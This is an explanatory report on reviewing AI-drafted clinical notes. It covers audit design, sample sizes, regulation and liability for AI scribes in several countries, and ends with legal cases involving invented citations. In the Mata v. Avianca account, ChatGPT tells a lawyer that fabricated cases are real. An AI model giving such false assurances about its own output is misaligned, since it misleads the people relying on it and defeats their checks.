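The lock is difficult to use with some AI scribes. *For the record* describes a comparison in which most products required the user to copy and paste the note into the patient's record. The record system then can't detect whether the pasted text is the corrected version or the original. Connecting the scribe directly to the record system would allow the lock to work.

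The system should interrupt the clinician only for a specific problem, such as an unresolved flag or an empty allergy section. A pop-up asking "Have you checked this note?" is easy to dismiss without thinking. Requiring an edit before every save would also be a mistake, because some drafts are correct and a busy clinician could satisfy the rule by adding a comma.

A second reader can catch errors that the first one missed. Clinicians in the paediatric trial caught 27% of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. Adding a second clinician with the same catch rate would raise this to about 47% (1 − 0.73²) if the two missed errors independently. The increase would probably be smaller in practice, because both may overlook many of the same errors.

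A second reader is more useful when they have a different task or source from the first. For example, a pharmacist could calculate a dose without seeing the figure in the draft. Few clinics can do this for every letter, so it makes sense to reserve it for high-risk items. None of the studies of AI drafts described here tested adding a second reader before release.

Patients can check facts about themselves that no colleague would know. The patients in Healthwatch England's reports found errors only after release. Clinicians could read the medicines, allergies and plan in the draft aloud to the patient before they leave. This would take less than a minute in many consultations and might catch an invented aspirin allergy. It won't catch errors the patient can't recognise, and there seem to be no trials of it with AI drafts.

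### Measuring what reviewers miss

A clinic can't tell whether any of these steps works unless it measures the errors that remain after review. Yesil recommends comparing the unedited AI drafts with the signed records. An auditor also needs the source record, because this comparison won't reveal an error that appears in both versions.

With all three texts, the auditor can sort errors into those the reviewer corrected, those the reviewer missed and those the reviewer introduced. The clinic has to keep the unedited drafts for this, but in a separate audit store where nobody can mistake them for part of the patient's record.

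Measures of change in meaning, like counts of edits, may understate important corrections. Small and colleagues used a language model to estimate how much editing changed the meaning of each hospital summary. The average change was 2.4% for LLM summaries and 4.9% for clinicians' summaries, but correcting one digit in a dose might hardly affect such a figure.

Clinicians' own notes are also a poor reference for checking AI drafts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* examined 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections that developers use as reference answers. It reported that every note differed from its transcript in at least one important way, and that the two collections averaged about 7 and 11 discrepancies per note. An auditor who compared AI drafts with those notes would count some correct statements as errors and miss some real errors.

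Planted errors measure the catch rate more directly, since the clinic knows exactly what reviewers should find. Suppose that reviewers see 100 planted errors and catch 50. The 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.10

so the true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. A test with only ten errors would have a margin of about 31 percentage points, too wide to show whether a new checklist had helped. The clinic also needs enough errors of each kind, because a good result for additions could hide a poor one for omissions.

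Omissions are hard to create for a test. When the same researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, 55 of 126 attempts failed their checks, usually because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Whoever prepares the test should search the whole note for the fact before using the note.

Errors planted to test reviewers must never reach a patient. The safest way is to use invented patients in a copy of the record system, although reviewers may be more or less careful there than usual. A clinic that plants errors in live work needs a lock that stops the document from going out, and staff should know that such tests take place, though not necessarily when.

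### How many released documents to check

Audits of released documents show what reached patients and colleagues under ordinary conditions. Their main limitation is the sample size they need. As with the prescription renewals in Utah, if a random sample of n documents contains no serious errors, a clinic can be 95% confident that the serious error rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than 1 in 100 documents has a serious error, the clinic therefore needs a random sample of about 300 with none. The last column assumes ten minutes per document, as in the research by Croxford and colleagues.

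| Error rate to exclude | Clean documents needed | Auditor's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | About 60 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 5,000 hours |

Every document in the sample has to be free of serious errors. If the auditor finds one, the clinic would need a sample of 473 documents with no other serious errors to rule out a serious error rate of 1 in 100.

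The calculation also assumes that the auditor finds every error. An auditor who catches only half would need about 600 documents with no detected errors, because a true error rate of 1 in 100 documents would appear to be 1 in 200. The auditor should therefore have the source record, more time than the original reviewer and a written definition of a serious error. Fox and colleagues found errors in 28% of notes under one standard and 97% of the same notes under another, so a clinic that changes its definition between audits could mistake the effect of the new definition for an improvement.

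A practice that audits six letters a week checks about 300 in a year. That workload is manageable, but the supplier may replace the underlying model several times in that period, and results for the old model may not apply to the new one. Practices that use the same product could pool their audits to reach 300 sooner.

It also makes sense to check some documents because they are risky, such as those with a dose change or an automated flag. The clinic should keep these separate from the random sample when it estimates the error rate. A sample of flagged notes alone would make errors look more common than they are and miss the many omissions that the software never flags.

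Reviewers should see the results, with examples from their own work, so that they learn which terms to compare with the chart.

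## Who answers for an error, and what do the rules require?

Official guidance generally makes the clinician who approves an AI draft responsible for its contents. If an error harms a patient, the clinician's employer may have to pay, but may be able to recover the money from the supplier. The rules nearly always require clinicians to check the draft, but seldom specify what to check it against or how long to spend.

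### What the signer has to do

In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 English-language documents from governments, regulators and health systems. Only 13 dealt directly with AI scribes, and the rest covered related subjects such as medical devices, privacy and professional conduct. Verification was the main safeguard in the scribe guidance, and professional rules reinforced it, but the documents differed on what kind of duty it was.

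| Issuing body | What it expects of the clinician | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Australasian Institute of Digital Health | Confirm that the notes are "true, accurate, and complete" | Authorship |
| Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care | Answer for the quality and accuracy of the summary | Record quality |
| College of Physicians and Surgeons of Manitoba (Canada) | "Verify and validate" AI text before it enters the record | Professional discipline |

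Which rule applies could matter after a mistake. If the clinician counts as the author, an examination the AI invented is the clinician's own false statement. If the duty concerns the quality of the record, the clinic also has a reason to find and fix the error. Under a disciplinary rule, a doctor could be penalized for not checking the output even if no patient was harmed.

None of these three formulas specifies whether the clinician should compare the note with the transcript, the recording, the care plan or their own memory. A doctor who rereads the draft and one who compares it with the transcript could both claim to have verified it, but only the second would reliably notice a missing "null".

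Atiku calls this arrangement a "drafting fiction", meaning that AI text counts as provisional until a clinician approves it, and that approval changes its official status whether or not anyone has made it more accurate. The term doesn't imply deception. Atiku selected and coded the documents alone, so the analysis is better evidence of what guidance leaves out than of how common each rule is.

Ontario's privacy commissioner requires the software to flag text that nobody has reviewed and block its disclosure until somebody has. A similar block might have stopped the false diabetes diagnosis in London, although someone could still release an unread note by clicking "reviewed".

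Privacy rules can also make verification harder. NHS Scotland wants suppliers to delete patient data from consultations automatically unless there is a legal or operational reason to keep it. Once the recording and transcript are gone, an auditor can't compare the note with what people said, and in a dispute the patient and the doctor have only the note and their memories. Keeping recordings also has risks. Ontario's commissioner warns that removing the speaker's identity from a voice recording may be virtually impossible. Health authorities in Manitoba tell clinics to set retention to 30 days, which seems a sensible compromise if the clinic audits its notes within that time.

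### Are AI scribes medical devices?

In Great Britain, most AI scribes that only write notes are not medical devices. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices there, explains which products qualify in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). A product is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. The manufacturer's advertising counts as evidence of that intention.

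| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
| Drafts a letter or discharge summary from the chart for the clinician to review | No |
| Suggests clinical codes for conditions named in the conversation | No |
| Summarises the consultation and offers possible diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Only summarises, but the manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis" | Yes |
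| Saves the transcript without review and orders tests by itself | Yes |

The first and fifth products in the table could run identical software. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" doesn't exempt a product if its marketing implies that it is for diagnosis. A summarising scribe doesn't become a device just because it sometimes invents a diagnosis. The MHRA expects manufacturers to reduce that risk through design before relying on warnings.

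All the exempt examples assume that a clinician will review the output. The exemption therefore relies on a safeguard that lets many errors through.

The decision surprised many doctors. Until then, a supplier had to register its scribe as a Class I device (the lowest-risk class) to join the NHS list of suppliers, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. The College argues that a summary involves judgement, because the software selects what is important enough to include, and expects more responsibility for errors to fall on individual clinicians and hospitals. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a similar complaint, that the ruling leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. Another worry is that some scribes discard sound classed as inessential before transcribing the rest, so a word could be lost before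 there is a transcript to check.

The College is right that summarising involves judgement, as the audits of omissions show. But Class I registration was a weak protection against inaccurate notes, because the British rules require certification by an outside body only for devices in Class IIa and above. A Class I scribe therefore did not have to be tested independently.

The bigger loss from exemption is probably oversight after a product goes on sale. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, device manufacturers must monitor their products in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA. Suppliers of exempt scribes have no such duty under device law, though the NHS still requires them to complete a clinical safety assessment before hospitals use the product.

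NHS England and the MHRA wrote to hospitals on the day of the decision. Their letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026), makes users responsible for reviewing, validating and approving AI text before anyone relies on it for a patient's care. Under the letter, hospital boards should also train staff, monitor the results, make incident reporting clear and secure contractual rights to check performance, including when the supplier updates the model.

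The letter lists automation bias as a risk, but it also describes capacity for additional appointments as a hoped-for benefit of scribes. Those appointments could use up the time needed for checking. An American psychotherapist interviewed by HealthDay (2026) already spends time correcting his scribe's notes and worries that managers will schedule more patients because they expect the scribe to save time.

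### The United States, the European Union and Australia

Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at the hospital group MedStar Health, told HealthDay that the US had no federal safeguard for vetting AI scribes in May 2026. The federal office that regulates electronic health records had proposed to loosen its rules further by dropping requirements for developers to test record software with doctors and nurses, and to supply "model cards" that describe how an AI tool was built and tested. Officials argued that few clinicians had used the cards. The American Hospital Association wanted to keep them because hospitals otherwise know little about how a tool works.

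Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a federal law, software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment can avoid regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, it lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they needn't rely primarily on the software. This test is useful because it concerns whether clinicians can check the recommendations, but it can't ensure that busy doctors do.

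California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their health. The message must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed it. The rule doesn't cover purely administrative messages, such as those about appointment times.

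California's law gives clinics a reason to have someone read each message, and it warns patients when nobody has. But it doesn't define an adequate review. In the study by Biro and colleagues, each faulty reply was sent unedited by at least seven of the 20 physicians. In a Californian clinic, those replies could have gone out with no mention of AI because a physician had read them. Patients would then have had less reason to question the advice, even though the review hadn't corrected it. The federal translation rule is stricter in one respect, because it specifies the skills a reviewer needs.

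In the EU, the AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, explains that a hospital must appoint qualified people to supervise each of these systems, and that they need the authority and technical means to override it or switch it off. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a later law has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Medical AI counts as high-risk mainly when it is, or is part of, a device that needs outside certification, so the oversight duty may never apply to an AI scribe that only drafts notes.

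Australian guidance is more specific about what reviewers should look for. Atiku reports that the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care warns of invented diagnoses, treatment steps that a scribe adds or leaves out, and word errors such as "mediation" for "medication". This is more useful to clinicians than a general instruction to check, but the guidance still doesn't set aside time for checking.

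### Who pays when an error harms a patient?

A doctor in the UK can't defend a negligence claim by blaming AI software. Medical defence organisations, which support doctors facing claims, say doctors must treat AI as "just another tool" (Pye, 2026, *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn*).

However, the doctor may not have to pay. According to NHS England's guidance, a hospital trust or GP practice has a non-delegable duty of care, which means it can't hand its legal responsibility for the patient to anyone else. If nobody else is clearly liable, or the supplier has too little insurance, the claim may fall on the trust or practice. It can then try to recover the money from the supplier, so NHS England wants contracts to settle each side's liability in advance.

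NHS England calls liability for AI "largely uncharted" and says case law is limited. A 2025 survey by the World Health Organization's European office found that only four of 50 countries had liability standards for harm caused by AI, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). Henrietta Hughes, England's patient safety commissioner, told the BMJ that there was no clear consensus.

Medical Protection wants the law changed. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, describes its June 2026 paper as a response to the liability gap that arises when AI recommendations influence doctors' decisions. Medical Protection warns that, without reform, doctors and the NHS could face claims over AI tools' mistakes, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* (2026). It has an interest in the outcome because it supports the doctors who would face those claims.

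English courts have not yet decided such cases, but they would probably apply the ordinary test of negligence. A doctor is not usually negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way, but a court can reject a common practice that has no logical basis. A GP who only skims AI drafts might therefore lose even if most GPs do the same. Leaving a dose unchecked would be hard to defend when looking it up takes less than a minute.

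An official investigation may provide some evidence before the courts do. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body announced one in August 2026, according to an article by the law firm Mills & Reeve on the new scribe guidance. The body looks for ways to make care safer and doesn't assign blame, so it won't settle who is liable.

### Is it reasonable to rely on the clinician?

Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argue that relying on clinicians to check AI output moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, who can't reliably detect the errors. They describe a specialist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Following the AI may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. A specialist who overrules it has to justify the decision in writing and reassure the patient,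 and risks a legal claim if the AI was right.

Such a doctor has a personal reason to agree with the AI even when they think it is wrong. The problem is different with an AI draft, because the doctor has almost no reason to keep a sentence they know is false. To protect the patient, the doctor has to notice the error, and making them liable does little to help with that if the error looks like ordinary clinical prose.

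A *Lancet* article by Abulibdeh and colleagues, summarised in HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), describes human oversight of AI as more symbolic than protective, because time pressure and automation bias reduce it to cursory approval. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, the legal scholar Price (2026) thinks that placing final responsibility on the physician poorly reflects how modern medicine works.

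The best reply is that the treating clinician knows things about the patient that nobody else can supply. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* cites clinicians' situational awareness and experience as reasons AI can't currently replace them. In the referral letter example, only the GP knew why she had stopped the naproxen, so no amount of testing by the developer could have found the error.

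Each argument is right about a different kind of error. A GP can recognise a false reason for stopping a drug, but can't tell that a software update has made the scribe omit allergies more often across the country. The supplier or a large health system could detect that by comparing notes from before and after the update.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes a division of duties that fits this well. The first two columns below follow its proposal, and the last adds an example of an error each party is well placed to find.

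| Who | Duties | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Define the intended use, document the limits, validate updates | A new version leaves out more allergies than the old one |
| Employer | Choose and test the product, train staff, monitor it, respond to incidents | Reviewers in one clinic rarely correct wrong abbreviations |
| Clinician | Interpret the output for this patient | The note records an examination that never took place |

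Holding clinicians to their share of responsibility is fair only if they are able to meet it. A commentary described in Duke Health's *Comment* sets four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. A doctor usually has full authority to change a draft letter, but more often lacks the time and knowledge, which depend largely on the employer and the developer.

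Only six of the 140 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* proposed rules that specify people's roles, how to escalate a problem and what regulators should require. The review warns that clinician responsibility can become a default legal position that doesn't prevent predictable failures.

According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Price's short-term proposal is for hospitals and regulators to give clinicians clear, limited checking tasks, with training and support. In the long term, he wants regulators and medical organisations to evaluate AI systems as independent tools that don't rely on constant supervision by a clinician. He warns that rushed care, most common in poorly funded settings, leaves little room for careful oversight. Hospitals could apply the short-term proposal to AI drafts immediately, for example by requiring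 the doctor to check allergies, medicine changes and follow-up against the chart, while the hospital takes responsibility for sampling the rest. The long-term proposal depends on evidence that doesn't yet exist for open-ended clinical advice.

### False citations in court

Lawyers face a simpler version of the same problem. When an AI draft cites a court case, the lawyer can check within minutes whether it exists, using the law reports or a court database.

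In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and received six cases that did not exist. He asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and the reply was yes. A colleague signed the court filing without looking up any of them. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases and told the judge, who fined the lawyer, his colleague and their firm $5,000.

Penalties have since become heavier in some courts.

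| Case | What was wrong | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Lacey v. State Farm* (California, 2025) | About nine of 27 citations were wrong, and at least two cases did not exist | The law firms had to pay $31,100 |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* (Alabama, 2025) | Two filings contained invented citations from ChatGPT | The judge publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case |
| *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (England, 2025) | 18 of 45 cited cases did not exist | The court referred the solicitor to his regulator |

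Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of such decisions, had recorded several hundred worldwide by the end of 2025. Many involved people representing themselves.

In the English case, the client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. The High Court ruled that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. Its examples included the National Archives' database of judgments and the official law reports. Penalties can range from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, referral to the police. The court also found that guidance alone was not enough and called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures.

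American rules have much the same effect. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) adds that how much checking an AI output needs depends on the tool and the task.

### What medicine can borrow from law

A clinician who signs a leaflet containing a dose should have read the formulary entry, just as a lawyer who cites a case should have read it. The English court's list of acceptable sources is also worth copying, because it spares each lawyer from deciding what counts as authoritative. Medical regulators could publish a similar list for doses, interactions and guideline thresholds.

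Looking up a case shows only whether it exists. Lawyers also have to read the judgment to see if it supports the argument, just as clinicians have to read the paper behind a reference. Much of what matters in a clinical note isn't in any published source, so a GP couldn't use a database to find out that the draft has left out a patient's near-faint on the stairs.

The greatest difference is that opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for mistakes in a court filing, and a judge may check the citations too. Even these checks sometimes fail. In *Lacey*, the retired judge handling the dispute was at first persuaded by the false citations and discovered the problem only when he tried to read the cases. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a trial judge in Georgia signed an order that relied on nonexistent cases, and an appeal court overturned it.

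Clinical letters have no opposing party to check them for errors, as court filings do. The next doctor usually assumes that the letter is correct, and the patient may not know enough to object, although Healthwatch England's reports show that some patients do. An employer can partly compensate by auditing released documents. Without audits, a clinic could have as many false statements in its files as the courts have found in theirs and never learn of them.
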